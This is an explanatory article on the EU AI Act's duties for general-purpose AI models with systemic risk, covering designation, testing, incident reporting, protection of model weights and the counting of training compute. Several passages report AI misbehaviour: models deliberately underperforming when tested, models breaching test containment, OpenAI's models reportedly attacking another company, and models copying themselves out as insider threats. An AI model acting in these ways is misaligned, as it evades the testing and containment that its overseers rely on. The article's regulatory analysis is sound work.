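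The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, not with a fixed level of ability. It also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP that is forecast to score well below the leaders would have a reasonable case. The company in the example would have a weaker case, unless the leading models were by then far more capable than any model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP can be.

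A provider can also accept that its model is highly capable but argue that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. The Commission does not accept safeguards as such a reason. A model trained to refuse questions about biological weapons may still contain the dangerous knowledge, and somebody has to check that the refusals hold. The provider can still count the safeguard towards its duty to reduce risks.

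Before rejecting the company's arguments, the Commission must send it a draft decision and let it respond. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the company's duties continue while it waits. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when the company learns of the decision. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties have applied since the model passed the threshold, so a company that postponed its security work while waiting would have been in breach.

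Article 52 lets a provider make these arguments "with its notification", which may come months before anyone can test the finished model. The article doesn't expressly let the provider try again if the model turns out weaker than forecast. Providers can request a reassessment after six months, but only for models that the Commission has designated individually.

### Designating a model below the threshold

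The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII, which it can also amend. Its examples are tests of the model's capabilities, the number of users, scalability and access to tools. It also says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP might therefore enter the upper tier because it can operate other software for hours without supervision.

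The provider's duties then begin when the Commission informs it of the designation. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but it must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If a provider passed the threshold and failed to notify the Commission, the Commission can also designate its model, but the duties apply from the day the model met the condition, and the provider risks a fine.

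Designation also covers models that the first route misses. The European Commission says in its guidelines that, until it adopts further criteria, providers must notify it of a model only if enough compute went into the original training or into modifying a model that already has high-impact capabilities. Article 52, read literally, is broader and requires notification of any model with such capabilities, however little compute the provider used. Under the guidelines, a developer that matched the leading models with less than 10^25 FLOP would not have to notify the Commission, which would have to find the model itself.

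The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. Its account of the scientific panel's November 2026 meeting, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, describes requests for information about recent incidents but does not mention the designation of any model.

### Testing the model

Article 55 sets out the upper tier's main duties, the first of which is to evaluate the model. The European Commission says the evaluation must follow standardised protocols, use state-of-the-art tools and include adversarial testing. The Commission's *Recital 114* page particularly emphasises testing before the first release and allows internal or independent testers.

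The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's Code of Practice expands these few lines to about 35 pages. Testers should try to bring out the model's full capabilities, because an attacker will do the same. To do this, testers may give the model tools and extra computing time, train it further or use a version without safeguards. They must put in at least as much effort as the people likely to misuse the model, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming when it detects a test. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for testing with most risks and methods.

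The Code is stricter than the recital about outside testers, since signatories must normally use independent testers as well as their own. They may skip the independent testers if the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified, in which case they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk. The second exception is reasonable while few organisations can do such work, but a company in a hurry has little reason to search hard. The AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence that outside testers need, and published a report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

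After release, signatories must give enough independent testers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against testers who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 working days.

### Deciding whether the risks are acceptable

Every signatory must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for other risks, including threats to fundamental rights and non-discrimination. This may do little for the Munich applicant, because the legal definition of systemic risk covers only risks specific to the most capable models, and a tendency to mark down gaps in a CV is probably not one of them.

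For each of the four risks, the signatory defines measurable tiers of danger, based mainly on what the model can do. For biological weapons, a model in a low tier might summarise published research, while one in a high tier might guide a beginner through laboratory work. The signatory must define at least one tier that the model has not yet reached, describe the safeguards each tier would require, and leave a safety margin for mistakes in its tests. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict access or withhold the model, and assess the risks again.

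One safeguard in the Code is releasing a model in stages, starting with vetted users. A commentary on Mondaq, a website that carries articles by law firms, gives Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos as an example. Anthropic limited the model to selected partners because of its hacking ability, to give people who defend computer systems time to prepare. This fits the Code, which Anthropic has signed, but the commentary does not show that the Code caused the decision.

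The provider decides what counts as acceptable. The AI Office can examine its reasoning, because the provider must submit a report that justifies the decision, states what would invalidate it and includes all relevant test results. The report must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the AI Office doesn't have to rely on the provider's summary.

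The Code also governs who inside the company makes these judgements. At a large provider, the executive who monitors the risks should not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses on this division of responsibilities because it needs clarifying more than the Code's other rules on internal management.

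### Reporting serious incidents

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines, which run from the day the provider learns that its model was involved.

| Harm to which the model led, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
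| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company must report an incident even if it only reasonably suspects that the model contributed. The company must update the report at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

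Downstream companies will often notice an incident first. If the hiring tool unlawfully discriminated against women and the Munich firm traced the cause to the model, the 15-day deadline could apply to the AI company once it learned of the incident. The Code therefore requires signatories to tell downstream providers about any direct channels for reporting incidents.

Near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't, have no specific reporting deadline, so a developer may not have to report promptly when a model escapes from its test environment but harms nobody. The AI Office can still ask about such cases. According to the European Commission, in autumn 2026 the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic, with questions from the scientific panel, about every instance in which their models had breached containment.

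### Why stolen weights undo the other safeguards

Most safeguards work only while the provider controls the computers that run the model. When someone sends a request through the API, the provider can check it, block a dangerous answer, keep a record and close an abusive account. A thief who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere without any of these controls. The copy will still tend to refuse dangerous requests because it was trained to, but the thief can remove the refusals with a little further training.

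The damage from a theft is also permanent, because the company can't recall the stolen copy or correct its faults, and the thief can duplicate it at almost no cost. Even keeping a dangerous model off the market protects nobody once someone else has the weights.

A model's weights are hard to produce but easy to carry. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. The European Commission estimates that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros. A thief would get the result of that spending and whatever the company had learned about training models well.

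According to the text on activeMind.legal's *Article 55* page, the provider must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act doesn't specify which attackers the protection must withstand.

### What the Code requires against theft

The European Commission's Code requires each signatory to set a "Security Goal" that states which attackers it aims to protect against. The goal must cover outside attackers without state backing. The Code defines these as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, and who start with extensive tools for attacking computer systems but no access to the company. The goal must also cover insiders and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do now and will soon be able to do.

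The Code then lists measures that every signatory must take or replace with equally effective ones. The table shows the main measures for the weights.

| Danger | Measures in the Code |
|---|---|
| The company loses track of a copy | A register of every device and location that stores the weights, and alerts if someone copies them to a device outside the company's control |
| Someone steals a disk or intercepts a transfer | Strong encryption, with the keys in a dedicated security chip |
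| Someone reads the weights while the model is running | Decryption only into temporary memory and, where appropriate, hardware that isolates the calculation from the rest of the computer |
| An attacker gets in through software that uses the weights | Access only for approved people and programs, with a check at least every six months; security reviews of the software; limits on outgoing data |
| An intruder enters the data centre | Entry only for staff who need it, and regular inspections |
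| An employee steals the weights | Background checks, training for colleagues, and few people with direct access |
| The model copies itself to another computer | Sandboxes, which are closed environments that separate the model from other systems |

Limiting how fast a server can send out data is a simple measure that can help protect a model's weights even after a break-in. At 100 megabytes a second, an attacker needs less than three hours to steal a terabyte. At one megabyte a second, the same theft takes more than eleven days, which gives the security team far longer to notice. The limit hardly affects customers, because a written answer is tiny compared with the weights.

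The last row is unusual for a cybersecurity rule because the Code's definition of an insider threat includes AI models as well as people. A model already runs inside the company's systems and may have permission to use some of them. The break-in at Hugging Face made this danger less hypothetical. In that case, OpenAI's models attacked another company rather than stealing their own weights, but a sandbox has to prevent both.

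More capable models also change who fits the Code's description of outside attackers. The commentary on Mondaq cites reports that people without formal security training used Claude Mythos to find software flaws and build working attacks. With such a model, a handful of amateurs might do what took ten professionals when the Commission published the Code in July 2025. Many more groups would then fit the description, and ten professionals with the same model would exceed it. A company that set its security goal in 2025 and never revised it could be badly underprotected.

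Signatories must test their defences as well as build them. The Code calls for frequent simulated attacks, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, tests of staff integrity and a security team that responds to alerts. It requires regular independent reviews only if the company's own expertise is inadequate. The company makes that judgement first, and a company that overrates its security staff is the least likely to call in a reviewer. The Code is stricter about model evaluations, which normally require outside testers. Theft of the model could make their results irrelevant, so it is hard to see why security should get less outside scrutiny.

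### How much the provider decides for itself

The Code sets a minimum but leaves the provider considerable freedom above it. The provider chooses its Security Goal, may replace the listed measures with its own if these achieve the same purpose, and may strengthen its protection in stages as the model becomes more capable. Several measures apply only "as appropriate".

A company's most important choice is whether to prepare for attacks by foreign intelligence services. The Code never names them, but they could count among the other attackers that a company expects. A developer of one of the world's leading models could hardly claim that no government wants its weights, but a company whose model only just passes the threshold might plausibly claim this.

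The signatory must explain its choices in the report to the AI Office, including the goal, the measures and how far they follow recognised guidance. The Code's example of such guidance is a report on securing model weights by RAND, an American research organisation. The AI Office receives this information without redactions, except those that national security laws require. The public gets at most a summary without sensitive details. This is sensible because a full account would help attackers, but it means outsiders can't judge whether the protection is adequate.

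The Code also exempts a model from all its security measures if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. This holds if the free model is better at everything, but the Code doesn't specify how to compare models with different strengths. A model that is weaker overall but better at designing viruses would still be worth stealing. Each time a developer publishes the weights of a stronger model, other companies may be able to drop security measures that were previously required.

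Article 55 contains no such exemption, so the AI Office could find a signatory's protection inadequate even if the company had followed the Code fully. The company would have a strong defence, because the Act lets providers rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and one could eventually specify which attackers a provider must withstand.

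### Are these duties too heavy or too weak?

Companies have complained about the burden of the AI Act since before these duties applied. Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reported that the Commission's guidelines were partly a response to this criticism. The complaint is strongest for companies just above the threshold. A developer whose model is far behind the leaders must still write a framework, look for outside testers and secure its weights while it waits for the Commission to consider its arguments.

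The Code reduces this burden for some providers. Small and medium-sized companies may submit less detailed reports. A provider can also rely on an earlier assessment if its new model scores no higher than an already assessed one on the relevant tests, raises no new risk scenarios and has no known differences that would increase the risk. In that case, it needs no outside testers and doesn't have to publish a summary. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, has published a free template, based mainly on the Code, that companies can start from.

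For the largest developers, part of the work isn't new. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft of the chapter with commitments and practices that leading companies had adopted voluntarily. The extra cost to such a company comes only from requirements that go beyond what it already does. At companies that have neglected security, improving it is likely to account for much of that cost. The Future Society's 2023 estimate of compliance costs did not include the protection of weights. Still, a company that has spent tens of millions of euros on a model has its own reasons to stop others from copying it, so the law matters mainly where the company's loss from a theft would be smaller than the harm to everyone else.

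Critics on the other side fear that the duties will not be enforced. Before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, researchers and civil-society groups wrote a letter urging it to use them "with confidence and resolve". In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, said that regulators should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. She warned them not to neglect biological risks and loss of control just because there had been no visible warning.

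This criticism is more serious because the Code lets providers define their own risk tiers and choose their own Security Goal. A company under pressure to release a model before its competitors may define lenient tiers or choose a modest goal. Uniform limits would prevent that, but regulators would have to know where to set them, and methods for testing these models are still developing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats the chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations worldwide. Such a minimum is defensible if someone with enough expertise checks the tiers and goals that companies set under it.

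A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the AI Office had 145 staff, 38 of them in its AI safety team. They would have to judge test results, risk tiers and security plans from companies that employ far more specialists. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office's first formal requests for information, on 29 August 2026, covered model security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. If the answers aren't enough, the office can evaluate a model itself.

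## How is training compute counted?

A developer has to estimate its model's training compute, either from the model's design or from how much it used its chips. The European Commission accepts both methods, and any other that is accurate enough, when a provider works out whether its model exceeds 10^23 or 10^25 FLOP.

### Counting from the model's design

For most large language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

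training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters that take part in processing each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training run.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, the network predicts the next token. Each parameter multiplies an incoming number, and the chip adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. In the backward pass, the training software traces the prediction error back through the network. This takes two calculations, one to find how each parameter should change and one to pass the error back to the previous layer. Each calculation adds two operations per parameter, for a total of six. If a developer freezes some parameters, the chip can skip the calculation that would change them, so a frozen parameter needs only four operations.

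Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The formula leaves out the work of comparing each token with the others in the same text, which grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues, in a study for the Joint Research Centre, put the total at 4.06 × 10^25 when they include such details. The short formula's result is only about 6% lower because most of the training texts were around 8,000 tokens long, and only about 5% of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens. A developer that trained mainly on very long texts would need the detailed calculation.

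The European Commission's condition for using the short formula seems to contain a mistake. It requires the number of parameters to be well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. For an input of 131,000 tokens, one twelfth is about 11,000, and any modern language model has far more parameters than that. The 2020 paper on scaling laws that the Commission cites instead compares the length of the input with the width of the model's layers, which is a much stricter test.

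In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component sends each token to a few of the sub-networks, called experts, and the rest stay idle. Erben and colleagues therefore count only the active parameters, those used for each token. A model that has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens has a training compute of about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the upper tier's threshold. Counting all 600 billion parameters would give 5.4 × 10^25, well above it. The Commission's version of the formula uses the total number of parameters, but only for models without this design. For mixture-of-experts models, a provider multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass, which also leaves out the idle experts.

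### Counting from the chips

The second method needs no knowledge of the model's design:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the training run achieves. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and for other calculations to finish.

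Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the company used up to 16,384 H100 chips and achieved a utilisation of 38% to 43%, depending on the stage of training. The model card gives 30.84 million chip-hours, which already combines the number of chips with the time. At a utilisation of 41%, the calculation is:

(30.84 × 10^6 hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (989 × 10^12 FLOP per second) × 0.41 ≈ 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP

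This is about 19% more than the short formula gives and 11% more than the detailed calculation gives. Part of the difference may come from hours when the chips Meta had reserved were idle or restarting after a fault.

The peak speed has to match the number format used in training. An H100 can do roughly twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a provider that uses the wrong speed will get a total that is wrong by a factor of about two. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so switching to 8-bit numbers may shorten training but doesn't change the total.

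Utilisation figures can also include work that providers need not count. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results of the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the number of operations from six to eight, a third more, without improving the model. The Commission lets providers leave out this repeated work, so they need a utilisation figure that excludes it.

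Training compute is harder to count for some experimental models because they replace most multiplications with much simpler operations on one-bit weights. Erben and colleagues suggest lowering the 6 in the formula to as little as 0.16 for such models, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP would count as about 2.7 × 10^24 and drop out of the upper tier. But they derive the 0.16 from the energy the operations consume rather than from how many there are, which conflicts with their own advice to count all operations equally. The Commission's rule on precision doesn't settle the question either, since these simpler operations may not be floating-point operations.

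### How accurate the estimate has to be

The European Commission requires an estimate that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. Providers must document their method, their assumptions and the uncertainty. The margin doesn't affect whether Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the threshold, because every estimate of its compute is about four times the threshold. But a provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25. A model with an estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 could be on either side of the threshold, and the Commission's annex on measurement has no special rule for such cases.

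The choice of method can matter more than the margin. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models whose developers had published enough information, and the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A provider near the threshold therefore has an incentive to use whichever method gives the lower figure. The researchers recommend that providers report both figures and that regulators use an average.

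Even the type of average could decide a close case. The study's main text uses the geometric mean, while its annex uses the harmonic mean, which is always lower when the estimates differ. If a model's two estimates were 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25, the geometric mean would be 1.006 × 10^25, just above the threshold, and the harmonic mean would be 9.92 × 10^24, just below it. Regulators would have to choose one in advance. Reporting both estimates is still sensible, because large developers track the necessary figures anyway and a wide gap between them would show where to look for an error.

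### What "cumulative" means

The AI Act's upper tier depends on the "cumulative" amount of computation used for training. Under Recital 111, this includes computation for all activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pre-training (the first, usually largest, stage of training), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Further training between releases also counts, because the Commission treats later versions from the same initial training run as one model. Computation that customers use to run the finished model doesn't count.

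The European Commission interprets the recital broadly and tells providers to generally include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. But this applies only to the 10^25 threshold. For models without systemic risk, its guidelines count only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". Compute used to generate training data can therefore count toward the 10^25 threshold but not the 10^23 one. The Commission blurs this distinction in its published answers to common questions by describing both thresholds in terms of cumulative compute.

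Erben and colleagues proposed a narrower test for what counts toward the cumulative total. They would include computation that directly updates the final model's weights or creates training material specific to the model in its current state. They would exclude anything a developer could reuse to train a different model. The table compares the two approaches.

| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
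|---|---|---|
| Further training of the model | Counts | Counts |
| Answers that the model generates for its own reinforcement learning | Counts under the general rule | Counts |
| Training a separate model that scores those answers | Doesn't count | Counts only if the two models improve each other during training |
| Generating reusable synthetic data | Counts unless the data is public | Doesn't count |
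| Training the teacher model in distillation | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Training models that a developer later merges | Counts | Counts, with any shared base model counted once |
| Training existing models that serve as parts of a new one | Counts | Only the largest counts |
| Failed experiments | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

### Further training and reinforcement learning

Training after the first stage used to add little to a model's total compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that teaching Llama 3.1 405B from example answers took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1% of the original training. For DeepSeek-R1, an early 2025 model that works through problems step by step, they cite an estimate of about 20% for all training after the first stage.

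Much of that increase comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, software or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts can take far more computation than learning from them. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme example. Erben and colleagues estimate that choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took about 10^11, so counting only the training step would have left out more than 99% of the computation.

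Both approaches include the generated attempts in the cumulative total. The Commission's narrower wording for the 10^23 threshold is less clear about whether to include them, because generating an attempt doesn't itself change any weights, although the later update depends on it.

Erben and colleagues would also let providers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together use less than 20% of total compute, unless regulators ask for it. This saves paperwork, but a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of tracked training could then have actually used up to 1.125 × 10^25. The exemption would be safer if it applied only to models well away from the threshold.

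### Synthetic data

The two approaches differ most on synthetic data, which developers use when human-written text is scarce or not good enough. The European Commission counts the computation used to generate it, unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes discarded data, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. Erben and colleagues would count only the computation used to train on the ten.

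A hypothetical model has 100 billion parameters. Its developer adds a trillion tokens of synthetic text to its training data, selected from five trillion that an older model with 400 billion parameters generated. Generating a token needs only a forward pass, so it takes two operations per parameter instead of the six that training requires.

| Step | FLOP | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
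|---|---|---|---|
| Training on 12 trillion tokens of human-written text | 7.2 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts |
| Generating 5 trillion tokens with the older model | 4.0 × 10^24 | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Training on the best trillion | 0.6 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts |
| Original training of the older model | 3.0 × 10^25 | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| **Cumulative total** | | **1.18 × 10^25** | **7.8 × 10^24** |

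Whether a model falls in the upper tier can depend on whether the count includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Erben and colleagues give several reasons for excluding it. A developer can store synthetic data and use it for many models, much like a library of human-written text. The compute used per sample also depends on how many other samples the developer rejected, so two identical datasets can have very different totals. And a company that makes its own data shouldn't be worse off than one that buys it.

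These are good practical arguments, but the recital names synthetic data generation, as the researchers acknowledge, so the Commission could hardly have ignored it. The Commission's approach also fits the purpose of the count better, because a developer that uses a third of its computation to make better training data presumably expects a more capable model.

The exception for public data is harder to defend on that basis. If the developer in the example published its trillion tokens, the total would fall to 7.8 × 10^24, below the threshold, although the model's abilities would be the same. The Commission makes the exception because synthetic text on the internet may be impossible to tell apart from other text. That makes sense for data a developer finds online, but much less for data it generated itself and then published. A developer that buys synthetic data that isn't public has to count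 the compute used to generate it, a figure that perhaps only the seller knows.

### Teachers and merged models

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The European Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher from the student's total, even if the same company trained both. But Erben and colleagues include the compute used to run the teacher during the student's training, and the Commission's general rule appears to include it too.

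Excluding the teacher's training makes the count workable. Some training datasets draw on many models from different companies, and Erben and colleagues mention one that used 17 models, many with undisclosed training compute. Nobody knows how to work out what share of a teacher's training ended up in a student's abilities. But with this exclusion, a student can gain much of the ability of a teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP while its own counted compute stays small.

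Developers can also combine the weights of several models. If two companies fine-tune the same base model and a third averages the results, the third should count the base once and add both rounds of fine-tuning. The approaches differ when a developer uses separately trained models as parts of a new one, such as the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Under the European Commission's rule, four models trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP each would count as at least 1.6 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest, or about 4 × 10^24, plus any new training, because they expect the combined model mainly to use abilities its parts already have. They admit that developers could exploit this by hiding a lot of computation in models of similar size. The Commission's rule may overstate a combined model's abilities, but a provider can contest the classification, whereas the AI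 Office might never notice a model whose total is too low.

### Checking a declared total

The AI Office can start from the documentation that Annex XI requires, which includes training time, compute and energy use. Mondaq notes that the office's formal requests must warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The simplest check is to calculate the total both ways. The calculation based on chips needs only averages for the whole cluster. Records for each chip would be of little use, since some part fails about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips.

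Erben and colleagues suggest that a gap of more than a factor of ten between the two estimates would be evidence of a breach. That is far too lenient for a model near the threshold. A company could report a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP as 9 × 10^24, a gap of only about a factor of three. Since honest estimates rarely differ by more than a factor of two, any larger gap deserves an explanation. But a dishonest provider could understate its token count and its chip-hours by the same proportion, and the two estimates would still agree.

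Energy use offers a third estimate. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the 30.84 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B correspond to at most about 22 gigawatt-hours for the chips alone. If a provider reported that much energy but only a third of the chip-hours, the figures would be inconsistent. Cooling and other equipment complicate the comparison, and companies don't all measure energy in the same way. The Commission consulted on measuring energy use from April to 15 May 2026. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) links the consultation to plans for an energy label. According to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*, the aim is a common framework for measuring consumption and efficiency. Better energy figures would also help to check training compute, but they would be independent evidence only if they came from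 an electricity supplier or data centre rather than the model provider.

The AI Office can also test the finished model. If the model performs much better than others with similar declared compute, the provider may have understated its total. The provider may instead have found a more efficient method or trained the model on a strong model's outputs, so an unusual score justifies further questions but doesn't prove that the declaration was false.

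Cloud companies that rent out chips often have the best independent evidence of training compute. They track how many chips a customer used, for how long and how the chips were connected, because they need to for billing and maintenance. Tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network for two months suggest a large training run. Erben and colleagues point out that such records give only an upper limit, because the customer may have used some of the time for other work. A developer could also split its training between several cloud companies, and if it owns its data centres, no outside supplier has records of its use.

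### Finding undeclared training, and the missing powers

Regulators can check a declaration more easily than they can notice that one is missing. Erben and colleagues discuss two ways to identify who could have trained a model above the threshold. Cloud companies could verify the identity of customers who rent very large amounts of computing power, as banks do to prevent money laundering. Regulators could also keep a register of large chip clusters, based on company announcements, reports from chip sellers and, as a last resort, satellite images.

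A register of computing clusters would have to include fairly small ones. The American executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required companies to report clusters with a theoretical speed above 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s. But 10,000 H100s can reach the EU's training compute threshold in just over three weeks. A European register with the American limit would therefore miss many clusters capable of reaching the EU's threshold.

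The AI Act gives the Commission no clear power to set up either scheme. Article 91 lets the Commission request information from model providers, but Erben and colleagues consider it unclear whether the Act allows regulators to obtain data from cloud companies or make them identify their customers. Even a new EU law would reach only part of the industry, because about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need agreements with other governments, above all the United States. Until then, a provider could voluntarily ask its cloud company to confirm the figures. The AI Office could raise this informally. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when these fall short.

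Employees may be the most useful source in the meantime. EU law already protects people from retaliation if they report breaches of the AI Act, and an engineer who worked on a training run knows things that outsiders can't learn from estimates. Researchers have also proposed chips that keep a secure record of their activity, but in 2025 Erben and colleagues wrote that the necessary technology didn't exist yet and would need worldwide cooperation.

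If a company sells a model without declaring it, outsiders can still test it. If the model performs like those above the threshold, the AI Office can ask the company for its training compute figures. Outsiders cannot test a model that a company uses only internally, so the AI Office may have to rely on an employee's tip or signs of an unusually large computing cluster to learn that the model exists.

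## Does training compute show how capable or dangerous a model is?

Counting training compute carefully helps regulators only if models trained with more compute tend to be more capable or more dangerous. Heim and Koessler argue that they do, because more compute generally lowers a model's loss, a lower loss generally goes with greater capability, and greater capability generally brings greater risk.

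### From compute to risk

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, averaged over a large sample, so lower is better. When researchers train larger models on more data with the same methods, loss falls along a fairly predictable curve. They call these regularities scaling laws, and a simple version looks like this:

loss = L + a × C^(−b)

C is training compute, and L is the loss that no amount of training can remove, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers fit a and b to their experiments. If b were 0.05, ten times as much compute would shrink the avoidable part of the loss by 11%, and a hundred times as much would shrink it by 21%. Each further improvement requires multiplying the compute, which is why thresholds are set in powers of ten.

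Lower loss matters to customers because a model that better predicts a chemistry textbook or a computer program has usually learned more about chemistry or programming. A more capable model is riskier partly because it can help an attacker do harder things. More people also use it, and for more important decisions, so its faults affect more of them.

Compute has practical advantages too. A developer can estimate the total before a training run starts, when there is still time to secure the weights. Test results arrive only once there is a model to test. A cloud company can confirm roughly how much computation a customer used without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. Compute is also hard to reduce just to avoid a rule. A developer might lower its score on one particular test without making its model much weaker, but as long as its methods stay the same, it can't cut compute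 without losing capability. (The Commission's exclusions, such as the one for published synthetic data, make this less true of the legal count than of the physical one.)

Training with more compute costs more, so a compute threshold mainly affects the richest developers. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips would cost about $7 million for a training run of 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for one of 10^26. They assumed an optimistic price of $1.80 an hour for an H100 and left out staff and experiments. Few university groups spend that much on one model. But the amount of computation a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years, so smaller organisations can gradually afford to reach a fixed threshold.

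### A way to choose which models to examine

Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look and spare the much larger number that almost certainly don't. They don't claim that a model above the threshold is dangerous. Other regulators use similar filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carries out a full assessment of the ecological risk only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks, although a large audience doesn't prove that a platform does harm.

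The duties attached to a crude measure should therefore be fairly cheap to comply with and easy to reverse. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) applies the same reasoning to three kinds of threshold. The examples in the second column are simplified.

| Threshold | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 10^25 FLOP | Developers can measure and forecast it early | Very imperfect guide to risk | Choosing which models to examine |
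| Capability | The model can guide a beginner through making a weapon | Closer to risk, and easier to assess than risk itself | Nobody can test it before there is a model | Deciding when a model needs more safeguards |
| Risk | The model must not raise the chance of a certain attack by more than a set amount | Concerns the harm itself | Estimates are still highly unreliable | Helping to decide where to set capability thresholds |

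Some industries rely on risk thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Aircraft engineers have long records of how parts fail, but nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted attacks. Koessler and colleagues warn that a strict risk limit would also give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates.

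The AI Act mostly follows this division of labour. Passing the 10^25 threshold leads to notification, testing and risk assessment, and the results influence which safeguards the provider needs. But every provider in the upper tier must protect its model's weights from the start. Heim and Koessler accept a few precautions of this kind if providers can drop those that prove unnecessary. The Act only partly meets this condition, because it gives providers no express right to contest their classification again if a model turns out weaker than forecast.

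### Is the link between compute and capability stable?

In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker disputed that training compute is a good proxy for risk, and warned that thresholds based on it might soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what the thresholds are for, but they concede much of her argument. They call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" because each of the three steps linking compute to risk is only a tendency, and the errors add up. If each step had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5.

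Heim and Koessler also acknowledge that a model's capabilities don't always improve smoothly as its loss falls. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones at some tasks, though this sometimes reversed at even larger scales. Other abilities have seemed to appear suddenly while loss fell gradually. Heim and Koessler still expected that if the link between compute and risk weakened, it would weaken slowly.

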